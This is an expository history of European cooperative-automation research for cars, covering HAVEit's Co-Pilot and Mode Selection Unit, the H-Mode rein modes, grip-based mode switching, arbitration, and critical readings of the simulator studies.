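Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues (2010) describe the system in *Towards Highly Automated Driving*. The system first had to build a picture of the road. Its software tracked objects with laser scanners or radar, aligned the tracks in time and space, and merged them. Cameras detected the lane markings. If map data or laser measurements of the road were available, the software used them to improve lane detection and extend its range.

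A module called the Co-Pilot then chose a manoeuvre. The car could slow down, hold its speed or accelerate, and it could move left, move right or stay in its lane, which makes nine combinations. The designers added two more: a safe stop in the rightmost lane, and emergency braking to a standstill. One algorithm estimated the risk of all eleven and discarded the most dangerous. Another rated the rest for qualities such as speed, comfort and fuel consumption and added up the ratings:

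*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

Here each *p* is a manoeuvre's rating for one quality, and each *w* is the weight of that quality. If the car is behind a slow lorry, changing lanes might rate 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for comfort, and staying might rate 0.5 and 0.9, with fuel making no difference. With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for comfort, changing lanes scores 0.75 and staying scores 0.62, so the car favours changing lanes. With the weights swapped, staying scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.55. Flemisch and colleagues say that the weights tune the "character" of the Co-Pilot. The weights are HAVEit's closest equivalent to a horse's temperament, though an engineer chooses them.

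A separate algorithm built a tree with the current manoeuvre at the root and the possible next manoeuvres as leaves, each with the automation's preference rating. Löper and Flemisch had presented this approach in 2009 as a building block for both H-Mode and HAVEit. The Co-Pilot combined the results of all three algorithms so that it did not rely on any one of them.

The next module planned the path. Every path had to end in a stop within the stretch of road that the sensors covered, because a traffic jam could be just beyond it. For example, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has sensors covering the next 100 metres may go no faster than about 114 km/h, even if it starts braking immediately.

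This planner could not steer around an obstacle. It headed straight for the chosen lane and stopped if something was in the way, so the manoeuvre level had to find a lane change to get past it. Flemisch and colleagues made this simplification to save memory and computing time, because they wanted the software to run on the small computers of production cars. It also made the automation coarser than a horse. The driver beside the lorry who wants half a metre more room is asking for a different position in the same lane, but HAVEit's planner measured its progress by the distance to the lane's centre.

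Finally, a controller turned the path into steering, braking and engine commands. It aimed at a point some way ahead of the car to anticipate bends. It also had to work while a person moved the same steering wheel, unlike the controller of a driverless car.

### The Mode Selection Unit

The Joint System also had to detect whether the driver was too drowsy or distracted to drive. A camera tracked the driver's eye movements and gaze. The software also monitored steering, pedal use and lane keeping, because drowsy drivers weave more.

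The second method can't work in highly automated mode, because the driver isn't steering and so makes no corrections to analyse. CORDIS mentions the driver's own corrections only for the two lower modes. HAVEit therefore had the least information about the driver in the mode where a driver was most likely to doze off. A Loose Rein driver would still provide some steering information, because they have to add a little force in curves.

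The Mode Selection Unit used the driver's inputs, the assessment of the driver, and the state of the vehicle and the road to calculate which modes were available at that moment and which was best. A display showed the driver the available modes and the active one. If the active mode wasn't the best one, the unit started a transition.

That sounds like the automation that surprised airline pilots by changing modes by itself. Reiner Hoeger of Continental, who coordinated the project, told CORDIS that drivers had to select each mode by hand because automatic changes could confuse them. The two accounts can both be true if the unit mostly suggested or requested changes, as Flemisch and colleagues describe in their overview of the system. It could act on its own in an emergency or when part of the system stopped working.

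For handovers, the designers used what Schieben calls an "interlocked transition", or handshake, in which the driver or the automation gives up control only after the other has confirmed taking it. The automation therefore stays in control until it has detected the driver's hands, whereas a simple on/off system can disengage while nobody is holding the wheel. The later H-Mode car kept this principle in an extended version of the unit.

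### When the driver falls asleep

Suppose a driver is on a motorway in highly automated mode and begins to nod off. Pieced together from the descriptions by Schieben and CORDIS, the car responds roughly like this:

1. The camera picks up the change in the driver's eyes, and the assessment software reports drowsiness to the Mode Selection Unit.
2. The car tries to rouse the driver with lights, sounds or vibrations.
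3. If the driver has to take over, the car gives a visual and acoustic request and keeps driving in the meantime.
4. It checks for hands on the wheel and for signs of attention. If it finds both, it hands over.
5. If the driver doesn't react, the car slows down, pulls over and stops. This is the minimum-risk manoeuvre.

The last step closely resembles the 2003 memorandum's rule for a user who has collapsed. It also provides the backup that the hands-off car in DLR's ten-driver study lacked.

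However, the manoeuvre only works if the automation can still drive. If the driver falls asleep, the sensors still work, but if the lane markings disappear, the car may lose track of the lane. It may be able to keep going using map or laser data. Otherwise, it has to hand over or stop while it is losing track of the lane. Hoeger said that the system reassessed its surroundings every half second and looked two seconds ahead to decide whether it could cope. At 130 km/h, a car covers 72 metres in that time. Two seconds is very little time for a driver to look up, understand the road and take hold of the wheel, so in a sudden failure the outcome depends on how long the car can keep driving unaided.

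The stop also carries some risk. CORDIS describes the car pulling over to the side of the road, but in the Co-Pilot's list of manoeuvres it stops in the rightmost lane. On a motorway without a free hard shoulder, the car would be stationary in traffic. That is probably still better than a moving car with a sleeping driver and no working automation.

### What the simulator tests found

The Würzburg Institute for Traffic Sciences ran a first test of handovers in its simulator. Sixteen people drove for 50 minutes on a motorway, mostly behind another vehicle. Eight drove manually, and eight used full automation of steering and speed. Occasionally the traffic or the road changed in a way the automation could not handle, and the driver had to take over.

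Flemisch and colleagues report that drivers had no essential problems with this. They reacted especially fast when they knew the system's limits and could see a problem coming. When something happened suddenly and the automation didn't detect it, they reacted later than the manual drivers. No takeover led to a critical situation, and afterwards the drivers seemed to drive no worse than the manual group.

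The summary gives no reaction times, so it is impossible to tell how much later the drivers reacted. The absence of critical situations is weak evidence of safety, because with none of eight drivers getting into trouble, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion still reaches 37%. The slower reaction to undetected events is the more important result, because no alarm or handshake can help in those cases.

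The drivers found the system comfortable and easy to use, but complained that they still had to pay attention. They said they would rather drive than watch for moments when the system couldn't cope, and they knew they might become drowsy. Bainbridge had made the same argument about the situation these drivers had just been in for most of an hour. Hoeger told CORDIS that the overall response to the project's simulator tests was "overwhelmingly positive", a summary that omits these complaints.

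Flemisch and colleagues concluded that the tested version either automated too much or wasn't robust enough. Designers could give drivers more to do, or make the automation good enough that drivers could stop watching. The researchers tried a newer version that did some of both and called the results "promising", citing the project's 2010 validation report by Flemisch and Schieben, but gave no figures. The Würzburg test had no group that shared control with the automation, so it supports H-Mode's account of the problem but doesn't test its solution.

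DLR studied the transitions more closely in *How to interact with a highly automated vehicle* (Schieben, Temme and colleagues, 2011), in which eight people tried a first prototype in a fixed simulator. They rated ordinary transitions as easy to understand and handle, apart from some trouble with one of the switching devices. When the car rejected a mode change, all eight noticed and dealt with it safely. The takeover requests caused more difficulty because their design was too conservative.

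In another simulator study, *What happens when I push the accelerator pedal?*, Schieben, Flemisch and colleagues (2011) tested four prototypes with different ways for the driver to change modes. The demonstrators had started out with different designs, so a driver moving between them could not be sure what a pedal would do. For instance, pressing the accelerator in highly automated mode might briefly override the speed or switch the automation to a lower mode. Participants based their expectations on what the same prototype had done in its lower modes. After a 15-minute drive, most understood the design correctly, even if it had not matched their first guess. Some designs seemed harder to understand than others.

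Drivers here formed their ideas of an automated car by extending what they had just learned from the car itself. A design metaphor can help engineers keep the modes consistent with one another, and that consistency may help drivers more than hearing about the horse metaphor.

### What HAVEit took from H-Mode

Flemisch and colleagues credit H-Mode for the Joint System's touch signals, including the vibrations and double ticks drivers felt through the steering wheel and accelerator. H-Mode and HAVEit also shared the manoeuvre tree, the automation scale and the theatre technique. In HAVEit's version of the technique, a colleague's steering wheel and accelerator were mechanically coupled to the participant's, and representatives of the carmakers and suppliers took part before outside users did.

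Other similarities are harder to trace to one source. Having only a few modes, handing over control in steps and keeping the driver involved all fit the H-Metaphor. But they are also sensible responses to the problems in airline cockpits, so HAVEit's engineers could have arrived at them without the metaphor.

The differences are easier to see:

| | H-Mode at DLR | HAVEit |
|---|---|---|
| Main control | Active side-stick, later an active wheel and pedals | Steering wheel and pedals |
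| Effect of more automation | Stronger forces on steering and speed together | The car takes over speed, then steering |
| Hands in the highest mode | On the control | May come off |
| Main channel for messages | Touch, with sight and sound added | A display, with sound and touch added |
| Driver's say in an emergency | Restricted during the automatic manoeuvre | Driver can override at any time |

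The fourth row describes messages about modes and transitions, which reverses the order of importance in H-Mode. The steering of FASCar II shows what that can lead to. DLR's Karsten Lemmer explained that the wheel could stay still while the car steered itself, because no shaft connected it to the road wheels. A still wheel is comfortable for someone with their hands in their lap, but a driver who touches it can't feel where the car is going. The main point of the rein was to let the driver feel this through the hands.

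Carmakers had practical reasons for choosing this design. According to Schieben, one of the project's requirements was to combine functions already on sale, such as adaptive cruise control, with higher levels of automation. For a manufacturer that already sells speed control, adding steering is the cheapest next step, and each step produces something a salesperson can explain. Tight Rein and Loose Rein would have required new control hardware and a new way of driving from the start.

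HAVEit's partners also had a different idea of what it means for the driver to be in control. Hoeger said that many drivers feared they would no longer be in charge, and that HAVEit gave them a choice. Drivers could choose between modes and take over at any time. A rider can do this too, but can also influence the horse continuously without taking over. HAVEit made changes between modes much safer but left out most of the cooperation within them, at least in the highest mode. None of its published tests compared the two approaches, so they can't show how much the carmakers lost by leaving out that cooperation.

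Hoeger expected several of the ideas to reach production within five to ten years. GM's Super Cruise is now a familiar example of what HAVEit called highly automated driving.

### CityMobil's certified lane

HAVEit's car had to check on its own, every half second, whether it could handle the road ahead. CityMobil, another European project of the period, proposed the "eLane", a lane set aside for automated driving. Someone checks an eLane beforehand, so the car only has to detect whether it is in one.

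H-Mode's designers later used a similar idea to decide when a driver might hand over control. In *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues describe a "secure lane" on a specially certified road, for example one with no unexpected roadworks, and compare it to the eLane. Secured Rein, in which the automation drives alone for a time, could be available there. Certification can't rule out a tyre in the lane or a car that has just broken down, so the automation would still need to detect such obstacles and stop for them while the driver was looking elsewhere.

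## 2010 to 2016: the car prototype with three rein modes

H-Mode drivers still had to hold the wheel, although HAVEit's highest mode let drivers take their hands off it. In 2008 Schieben and colleagues had included the driver's continued involvement in the definition of highly automated driving, and suggested ensuring it by requiring a hand on the wheel. The next H-Mode car relaxed this rule by adding Secured Rein, a third mode in which the driver may let go for a time while the automation drives alone.

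Munich and DLR had built a joint demonstrator by 2011, and in 2012 researchers from both groups published results from a version called H-Mode 2D 1.0. Flemisch then continued the work at RWTH Aachen University and Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute near Bonn, where Baltzer and colleagues described version 1.1 in 2014. The "2D" presumably refers to a car's two directions of movement, along the road and across it, whereas NASA's first H-Mode vehicle moved along a single line.

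### The stick, the wheel and the windscreen

Klaus Bengler of the Munich institute and Flemisch describe the 2011 demonstrator in a chapter of *Zukunft der Fahrzeugführung kooperativ oder autonom?* (Bruder and Winner, 2011), the proceedings of a conference in Darmstadt. The demonstrator combined speed control that also worked in stop-and-go traffic, strong lane keeping, the virtual gravel pit, emergency braking and automatic swerving. The driver used one control for all of these functions, whereas carmakers mostly added such functions separately, much as aircraft manufacturers had done in the "one-box-at-a-time" cockpit.

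That control was usually an active side-stick made by Stirling Dynamics. In trials without automation, position feedback had worked best, with the stick's forward or backward position showing the car's speed. When the automation drove, the stick moved to match the current speed and steering angle, so a driver with a hand on it could feel both.

The team also built H-Mode with more familiar controls, a steering wheel and an active accelerator. Bengler and Flemisch say the concept does not depend on the kind of control. Schieben and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Lange in which haptic assistance on the wheel and accelerator helped drivers keep to their speed and lane and clearly reduced the workload they felt.

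Bengler and Flemisch state, however, that a stick can't show the driver by touch what the car will do later. It can press left now, but it can't signal that the car will change lanes in five seconds and then pass two lorries. They therefore proposed a head-up display, which projects images onto the driver's view of the road. The display in version 1.1 drew the automation's planned path so that it appeared to lie on the road.

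The idea came from Heiner Bubb, the former head of the Munich institute, whose doctoral work had begun with braking distances. His predecessor, Heinz Schmidtke, tells the story in the 2008 magazine issue that Bubb edited. On an airfield near Munich, Bubb estimated a car's braking distance from the difference in speed between its driven and undriven wheels. He then proposed marking the spot on the road where the car would stop. The patent went to BMW, where, according to Schmidtke, it lay unused until Japanese manufacturers brought out cars with head-up displays.

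Version 1.1 also had a touchscreen in front of the driver, which showed the name of the current mode and symbols for the human and the automation. Beeps of varying loudness and pitch were the only sounds.

### Who does what in each mode

| | Tight Rein | Loose Rein | Secured Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's hand | Firm grip | Light grip | Off the control |
| Keeping the car on its path | Mostly the driver, with light help | Mostly the automation | The automation |
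| Choosing the manoeuvre | The driver | The driver, by gesture | The automation |
| Changing the speed | The driver controls it and the automation adapts | The driver pushes the control and the automation holds the new speed | The automation chooses, but the driver can adjust it on the touchscreen |
| Colour of the path on the windscreen | Light grey | Blue | Dark violet |

Loose Rein now had a clearer division of labour than in the 2008 prototypes. The driver decided what the car should do, and the automation made most of the steering and speed corrections needed to do it. A driver who wanted half a metre more room when passing a lorry could push the stick slightly left. The automation would treat this as a request for a new position in the lane and hold the car there. HAVEit's planner could not handle that request.

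Secured Rein takes its name from a rider who lays the reins down or fastens them to the saddle. Baltzer and colleagues describe this as leaving all responsibility and control to the horse while the rider attends to something else. The mode was available only where the automation could handle the driving, for instance in the "secure lane" on a certified road. On today's SAE scale, it would count as Level 3 or 4 within that lane, while Loose Rein would be Level 2.

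Secured Rein also gives up haptic feedback, although the H in H-Mode stood for "haptic" as well as "horse". A driver who has let go can see and hear what the car is doing but can't feel the automation working. Baltzer and colleagues acknowledge that this driver is temporarily out of the loop. Bainbridge's objection to supervisory control therefore applies in full to Secured Rein, and the mode's safety depends on how the driver gets back into the loop.

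### Changing modes with the hand

A driver could change modes by pressing a button on the touchscreen. The driver could also switch on a "fluid" setting, for example at the start of the drive. With this setting on, a tight grip selected Tight Rein, a loose grip selected Loose Rein, and letting go selected Secured Rein if it was available.

Two kinds of sensor made this possible. Pressure-sensitive resistors measured how firmly the driver was squeezing, a technique that a student in Munich had worked on for a joystick in 2009. Capacitive sensors, which respond to skin as a phone screen does, detected whether a hand was there. A force sensor alone might not distinguish a very light grip from an empty stick.

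Grip force is never steady, so a single threshold would cause unintended mode switches. With a hypothetical threshold of 15 newtons, Tight Rein above it and Loose Rein below, a driver whose grip wavers between 14 and 16 newtons would switch the car back and forth several times a minute, and the steering would feel different each time.

Version 1.1 used hysteresis, which means the threshold for switching to Tight Rein was higher than the one for switching back to Loose Rein. For example, the car might enter Tight Rein when the grip rises above 20 newtons and return to Loose Rein only when it falls below 10 (both values are again invented). The driver whose grip varies between 14 and 16 newtons would then stay in the current mode, and only a deliberate squeeze or a clear relaxation would cause a switch.

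The gap also means the driver doesn't have to keep squeezing hard. After squeezing past 20 newtons once, the driver can relax to 12 newtons and stay in Tight Rein. Baltzer and colleagues give this as a reason for the design, along with the driver not having to control the force so precisely.

But hysteresis can contribute to mode confusion. At a grip force of 15 newtons, the car may be in either mode, depending on how hard the driver gripped earlier, so drivers can't work out the mode from their grip alone. They have to remember it, feel how strongly the stick guides them, or look at the display. A narrower gap between the switching thresholds would reduce this ambiguity but bring back some of the flickering between modes.

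The car signalled a mode change before completing it. When the driver relaxed their grip in Tight Rein, a faint arrow pointing towards Loose Rein appeared on the screen and the stick began to vibrate slowly. Another arrow followed and the vibration quickened, until a short burst marked the end of the change. If the driver or the automation cancelled the change, the arrows reversed and disappeared. A driver who had loosened their grip by accident therefore had a moment to notice and tighten it again.

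### Can a car read intentions from a grip?

Before version 1.1, the H-Mode researchers tested how well they could infer a driver's intention from grip force. They fitted a stick with force sensors and had participants do various driving tasks, changing the degree of automation either by grip or, in the control condition, with a button. Bengler and Flemisch report in Bruder and Winner's proceedings that grip force alone was not enough to estimate the driver's intention reliably. They thought it might be a valuable indicator, when combined with other measurements, of whether a driver was available and how quickly that driver would react.

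They give no participant numbers, force levels or error rates, so we can't tell how often errors occurred with the stick. One error in fifty might be tolerable when changing a radio's volume, but not when changing who steers. The finding still carries some weight because it went against a feature the researchers had hoped for since 2003, and because they had compared that feature with a button.

Three years later, Baltzer and colleagues called switching by grip quite intuitive for most people, because people naturally use more force when they want more effect. Both statements can be true, since an action may feel natural to the driver and still be hard for a computer to interpret. A hand also tightens when the car goes over a bump, for example. Hysteresis filters out small changes in grip and the gradual transition gives the driver time to cancel, but the automation can't use either to determine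 why the hand tightened.

### The interaction mediator

Baltzer's team placed software called the interaction mediator between the driver's hand and the car. It handled arbitration, the structured negotiation that settles on one action when the driver's and the automation's choices conflict. Its four parts dealt with the mode, the manoeuvre, the path, and the commands sent to the steering and engine. The mode came first because it determined how much influence the driver had over the other three.

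**The Mode Selection and Arbitration Unit** extended HAVEit's Mode Selection Unit. It is a state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and can move between them only through defined transitions. The team chose this structure to rule out a control deficit, in which nobody is driving, and a control excess, in which each partner drives as though the other were not driving.

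The driver normally started any change of mode. Baltzer and colleagues say that the automation did so only to move to a lower degree of automation, when its abilities no longer matched the situation. But their state diagram also includes changes that the automation starts when the driver is distracted or drowsy, as well as a failure state, an emergency brake and a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

A request for a new mode could fail. As with HAVEit's handshake, the driver had to be holding the control first, so if they pressed the button for Tight Rein while in Secured Rein without touching the stick, the car gave a warning and put the change on hold. If the driver let go in Loose Rein just as the secure lane was ending, the car could no longer offer Secured Rein. The driver wouldn't have felt a vibration in the stick, so the car used a warning sound and a picture with a request to put hands back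 on the control.

A hand on the stick does not necessarily mean that the driver is attentive. A driver who has been reading in Secured Rein and is frightened by a horn may grab the stick hard, which is the signal for Tight Rein. That driver would then be requesting the largest share of the steering while knowing little about the traffic. The diagram allows some mode changes only if the driver is attentive, which helps if the car can judge attention correctly.

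**Manoeuvre selection** used a score that the team called a "valential", a blend of "valence" and "potential". Potential describes whether the car can perform a manoeuvre in the current situation, and valence sums up the manoeuvre's advantages and disadvantages. Baltzer and colleagues don't give a formula for combining them, but multiplying them illustrates the idea. Suppose the car is behind a lorry. If changing lanes has a potential of 0.9 and a valence of 0.8, it scores 0.72, which is higher than the 0.5 for following the lorry, with a potential of 1 and a valence of 0.5. If another car then draws level in the left lane and the potential of changing lanes drops to 0.1, its score falls to 0.08, even if the left lane is still moving faster.

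The mode determined how the automation used the winning manoeuvre. In Secured Rein the automation carried it out, and could overtake on its own if it had enough reliable information. In Loose Rein it could suggest the manoeuvre, but the driver chose by making a gesture with the control, such as steering left, braking or accelerating. The software picked the manoeuvre that best fitted the gesture. In Tight Rein the automation mostly assumed that the driver wanted to follow the lane or the vehicle in front, and helped with that.

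The car can misread gestures. A push to the left could mean "change lanes" or "move over a bit", and the car has to tell them apart mainly by the size of the push. As a safeguard, the team had the path on the windscreen change as soon as the car had interpreted the gesture, so that the driver could correct a mistake. This works for drivers who are looking at the road, but it helps much less if they nudge the stick while reading a map, and the freedom to glance at a map was part of the original argument for the horse metaphor.

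Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt avoided the guessing by having the driver tap a manoeuvre on a touch display. Their system, Conduct-by-Wire, checks whether the manoeuvre is possible and may propose another if it isn't. A tap is harder to misread than a nudge, though the driver usually has to look at the display to make it. Bruder, Franz and colleagues report on simulator studies of the concept in the 2011 proceedings, the first with 44 participants. Drivers performed clearly fewer manoeuvres than when driving manually, but they still interacted with the car often. They felt that the car had the larger share of the task, yet rated the arrangement as cooperative. Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues compare the two concepts in *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014). They place Conduct-by-Wire mainly at the guidance level, whereas in H-Mode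 the driver and the car also share the control level below it.

**The Trajectory Adaption and Arbitration Unit** set the details of the path within a manoeuvre: the position in the lane, the speed, and the time gap to the vehicle ahead. In Loose Rein, the driver changed these by steering or accelerating as usual, and the new path appeared on the windscreen. In Tight Rein, the automation instead estimated the driver's intended speed and position from their inputs and helped the driver reach them.

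That reversal makes Tight Rein more accommodating than a car that always pulls towards the middle of its lane. However, its help depends on an accurate estimate. When a driver drifts to the right through inattention, the software has to classify the drift as a new target to support or an error to correct, and the steering alone may look the same in both cases.

**The Coupling Valve** combined the driver's and the automation's commands into one. The name comes from hydraulics, where a valve controls the pressure in a system. Baltzer and colleagues give the example of an assisted mode in which the automation provides 30% of the necessary steering angle. If a bend requires 10 degrees, the automation contributes 3 and the driver supplies the other 7. They describe the split in Loose Rein as nearly reversed, which would put the automation at about 7 degrees and the driver at about 3. In Secured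 Rein, the automation supplies all 10.

These shares describe an ordinary bend in which the driver and the automation are steering the same way. The driver is supposed to notice the current split from how much the car responds to a hand movement. This feedback is direct, but it comes only when the driver steers, so the three modes may feel much alike on a long straight road.

### A drive past a lorry

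A driver sets off on a three-lane motorway, enables fluid transitions and relaxes their grip, so the car switches to Loose Rein. The windscreen shows a blue path. When the car comes up behind a lorry, the automation rates the options of staying behind and overtaking.

When the driver pushes the stick to the left, the software interprets this as "change to left lane". The blue path on the windscreen swings into that lane, and the automation steers the car along it. The driver still makes the decision but doesn't have to make the small corrections. If the driver had only wanted a better view past the lorry, they would have seen the misunderstanding from the path and could have steered back.

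The driver feels uneasy alongside the lorry and squeezes the stick. The vibration runs through its stages, the path turns light grey, and the car switches to Tight Rein, in which the driver does most of the steering.

Then the driver looks away. The car is doing 120 km/h, and 150 metres ahead in the same lane a van is doing 60. The gap will close in nine seconds. Baltzer and colleagues divide the approach into four levels of criticality, and the car's response goes roughly like this:

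1. At low criticality, the head-up display marks the van, and the driver feels a double tick in the stick.
2. At medium criticality, a warning signal is added.
3. At high criticality, the stick vibrates and pushes back harder and harder, away from the van.
4. At extreme criticality, the automation decouples the driver. Moving the stick no longer affects the car, which brakes or swerves by itself.

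The driver loses influence gradually as the danger grows, and regains it by steering towards the automation's target path. Once the car is back on that path, the driver is fully coupled. The same logic applied when the car was leaving its lane, and the virtual gravel pit was a three-step version of it.

The car must warn early enough that the crash can still be avoided, but not so early that it produces false alarms, which drivers learn to ignore. Baltzer and colleagues mention both risks and say that decoupling the driver, among other things, still needed experiments.

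Two of their rules are also in some tension. A driver who steers, brakes or accelerates hard in an emergency is supposed to get a large share of control back, but in a very critical situation the automation is supposed to take control away. The rules are compatible if the driver reacts early and chooses the same way out as the automation. If the driver sees a gap on the right while the automation is set to brake, it is not obvious which of them prevails, and a wrong choice does the most harm in this kind of conflict.

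The wheel-and-pedal version of H-Mode would also need steer-by-wire to do everything the stick version did, including decoupling, because a driver can overpower the motor on an ordinary steering column.

### Twenty people on a simulated motorway

Baltzer and colleagues tested version 1.1 with ten women and ten men aged 19 to 34 (average 24.5). The simulator showed a three-lane motorway with other traffic on a screen that covered about 80 degrees of the driver's view, and participants drove with the grip-sensitive side-stick. Each session took two hours. After a questionnaire, participants used the theatre technique to help design the interaction. They then evaluated the prototype in two stages, with ten minutes of training in between, and commented aloud as they went.

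They gave their ratings on seven-point scales. The main figures that the team published are these:

| Item | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort with the distribution of control in Loose Rein (7 = very comfortable) | 6.1 | 0.85 |
| Steering during lane changes (7 = very good) | 5.63 | 0.76 |
| Awareness of the current mode (7 = highly agree) | 5.35 | 1.93 |
| Understanding of changes between modes (7 = highly agree) | 5.3 | 1.75 |
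| Timing of changes between modes (1 = too late, 7 = too early) | 3.95 | 0.76 |

Loose Rein was the most comfortable of the three modes, which the team had not expected. Participants' comments suggested that this was because it felt safer than Tight Rein and they enjoyed having more to do than in Secured Rein. This is the study's most encouraging result for H-Mode because participants preferred the middle of the scale to both ends. DLR's ten drivers, by contrast, had liked full automation a great deal.

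The comparison is not quite fair to Tight Rein. Steering with a side-stick was new to these drivers, and Tight Rein required the most steering. Every drive also began in Tight Rein, so participants used it when they had the least practice. With a steering wheel, the gap between the two modes might have been smaller.

The average rating for mode awareness was good (5.35), but the ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.93). If all 20 participants answered in whole numbers, at least two must have answered on the "disagree" side of the scale. So at least one in ten did not feel aware of the mode, even in a quiet simulator with the mode's name on a screen in front of them. Baltzer and colleagues write that participants "were generally mostly aware" of the mode, which describes the mean fairly but leaves out the people for whom the design didn't work.

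Asking people whether they know the mode can miss mode confusion, because someone who is confused may be completely confident about the wrong mode. A better test would have been to blank the screen and ask which mode was active, as in NASA's 24-pilot experiment. The replies would have been easy to score because the active mode was always available from the software.

The rating for timing has a similar weakness, because the ideal score of 4 is also the answer people give when they have no opinion. The mean was 3.95, and the small spread suggests that few participants found the changes much too early or too late.

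The study tested no other system, which limits what the ratings can show. They can reveal a serious fault, since a prototype that most people found confusing or unpleasant would have scored badly. They can also be used to compare the modes, because the same people rated all three using the same stick. They can't show that changing modes by grip is better than pressing a button, or that H-Mode is better than an ordinary car with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. People also tend to rate a new and clever machine generously when its builders are in the room. The obvious comparison was the same car with grip switching turned off, and version 1.1 already had buttons for changing modes.

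The study also did not measure safety, and the team published no data from it on reaction times, collisions or takeovers after a failure. The participants were young, and force thresholds that suit a 24-year-old's hand might not suit a 75-year-old with arthritis.

Baltzer and colleagues conclude that the changes between modes "have also been proven to be robust", but ratings from 20 people are too little evidence for that. They also say that the signals need detailed improvement and that experiments should determine how fast the modes should change.

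### Hands on or eyes on

Some of the Munich researchers had meanwhile turned to how drivers take over again after letting go. Damböck's dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *Automationseffekte im Fahrzeug* (2013), follows the effects of automation "from reaction to take-over", as its subtitle puts it. In *Übernahmezeiten beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, Damböck, Farid and colleagues worked with BMW engineers on how long drivers need to take over from highly automated driving. This matters as much for Secured Rein as for any hands-off car, because the driver must take over when the secure lane ends.

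One way to make the return easier is to do it in stages. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues examined whether a highly automated car that reaches a limit could ask the driver to monitor it for a while, without handing over the whole task. In H-Mode's terms, this resembles going from Secured Rein to Loose Rein and stopping there. The researchers compared monitoring with hands on the wheel against monitoring by eye alone, with 32 participants and another 16 in a baseline condition.

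This is close to the comparison that DLR's ten-driver study lacked. It helps separate the effect of holding the control from that of paying attention, although resting a hand on the wheel is not the same as sharing the steering.

The version with three modes became the standard account of H-Mode for cars. Altendorf, Baltzer and colleagues, including Martin Kienle from Munich and Matthias Heesen, the first author of DLR's 2010 study, presented it in the 2016 *Handbook of Driver Assistance Systems*. They describe comfort and safety functions on three levels of assistance and automation, with fluid transitions between levels, and a touch-based interface meant for all kinds of movement control. They consider it one of the greatest challenges in automated driving to offer many complex functions that the driver intuitively understands as one cooperative system, and they propose H-Mode as a solution.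 The prototype did combine the functions in one stick. It is less certain that drivers understood it intuitively, because some of the 20 participants in Aachen's study, all under 35, could not confidently say which mode they were in.

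## 2007 to 2019: the design principles drawn from H-Mode

While building prototypes, the H-Mode researchers tried to work out what makes any machine a good partner, so that engineers could apply the principles to systems without a side-stick or the horse metaphor. Flemisch, Bengler and colleagues published the fullest list of these principles in 2014, in *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*. They refined the framework by applying it to H-Mode and to Conduct-by-Wire, the Darmstadt system in which the driver commands manoeuvres. People from both projects wrote the paper, so both systems were likely to fit the framework well.

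Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, repeat the list and explain that cooperation is a "cluster concept". The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that games are extremely hard to define. Many have winners, teams or a ball, but no single feature is common to all of them. Cooperation is similar, so a car can be more or less cooperative depending on how many of the listed attributes it has and how strongly. This is sensible, but it makes the list hard to test. Flemisch and colleagues mention a threshold below which shared control no longer involves enough cooperation, but don't say where it lies.

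Written as rules that a designer could follow or break, with examples added, the seven attributes are:

1. Give the automation enough autonomy for the job it offers to do. A car that lets its driver let go must be able to stop for a broken-down vehicle without help.
2. Make the controls and signals fit human hands and senses (outer compatibility). DLR's accelerator broke this rule when its force grew so gently that most drivers didn't consciously notice it.
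3. Make the automation plan in terms that the driver recognises, and towards goals that the driver can accept (inner compatibility). "Overtake the lorry" is such a plan, but a string of steering angles is not.
4. Let each partner predict what the other can do and is about to do. The path on the H-Mode windscreen does this for the driver.
5. Allow the division of control to change during the drive. A driver who feels uneasy beside a lorry can squeeze the H-Mode stick and take over most of the steering.
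6. Provide a way to settle conflicts. The airliner at Nagoya had none that worked, and its crew and autopilot acted against each other until it crashed.
7. Balance adaptability with stability. A car might learn that its owner has a weak grip and lower the force needed for Tight Rein, but it shouldn't change that threshold in the middle of a bend.

The rules can conflict. A car that adapts to its driver, for instance, becomes harder for that driver to predict.

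### Inner and outer compatibility

The distinction between inner and outer compatibility goes back to Heiner Bubb in Munich. He described compatibility in terms of the effort a person needs to translate information from one form into another. For example, a driver has to work out which direction "steer −4°" on a screen means, but has almost nothing to translate when they feel the wheel move left.

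Flemisch and colleagues broadened the idea in 2008. In their version, outer compatibility concerns the places where person and machine meet, such as eyes, ears and hands on one side and displays and levers on the other. Inner compatibility concerns the processes inside each partner, including how each understands the situation and chooses an action. They also include emotions, values and ethics, but say that human factors research had not yet explored these.

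People and machines can be compatible without being alike, as a plug and socket are. The automation can use laser scanners and calculate far faster than a driver, as long as the two can work together. Flemisch and colleagues call overall compatibility the "product" of the inner and outer kinds. If each is scored from 0 to 1, an excellent stick (0.9) attached to an automation whose plans make no sense to the driver (0.1) gives only 0.09. Nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity, but the example shows that a good interface can't make up for an incomprehensible automation.

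The automation has a structure similar to a simple model of human thinking, which is meant to improve inner compatibility. It perceives, assesses the situation and then plans on four levels: the route, the manoeuvre, the path for the next short stretch, and the control movements. The driver should be able to concentrate on one level without losing track of the other three. In 2002, Schutte and Flemisch had discussed a "fluid" automation that would flow into whichever levels the driver was not attending to. If the driver is studying the route, for example, the automation does more of the steering.

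This kind of automation needs some model of its driver. Flemisch and colleagues were cautious about this because people also adapt, and two partners that keep adjusting to each other can become very hard to understand. They wanted to help the driver form a good model of the car first. This is close to Norman's view that machines shouldn't try to predict their users, though Flemisch and colleagues did not rule out such prediction for later.

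### Why averaging fails at a fork

Flemisch and colleagues introduce arbitration with the example of a car approaching a fork in the road, where the driver wants to go left but the automation is set to go right. They write that arbitration should lead quickly to a "joint will" and a "joint action".

Both branches are safe, but averaging them is not. If the middle of each branch is 3 metres from the barrier that divides the road, a car aiming for a weighted average of the two positions will arrive 3 − 6λ metres to the left of the barrier, where λ is again the automation's share of control. With equal shares, this distance is zero and the car hits the barrier.

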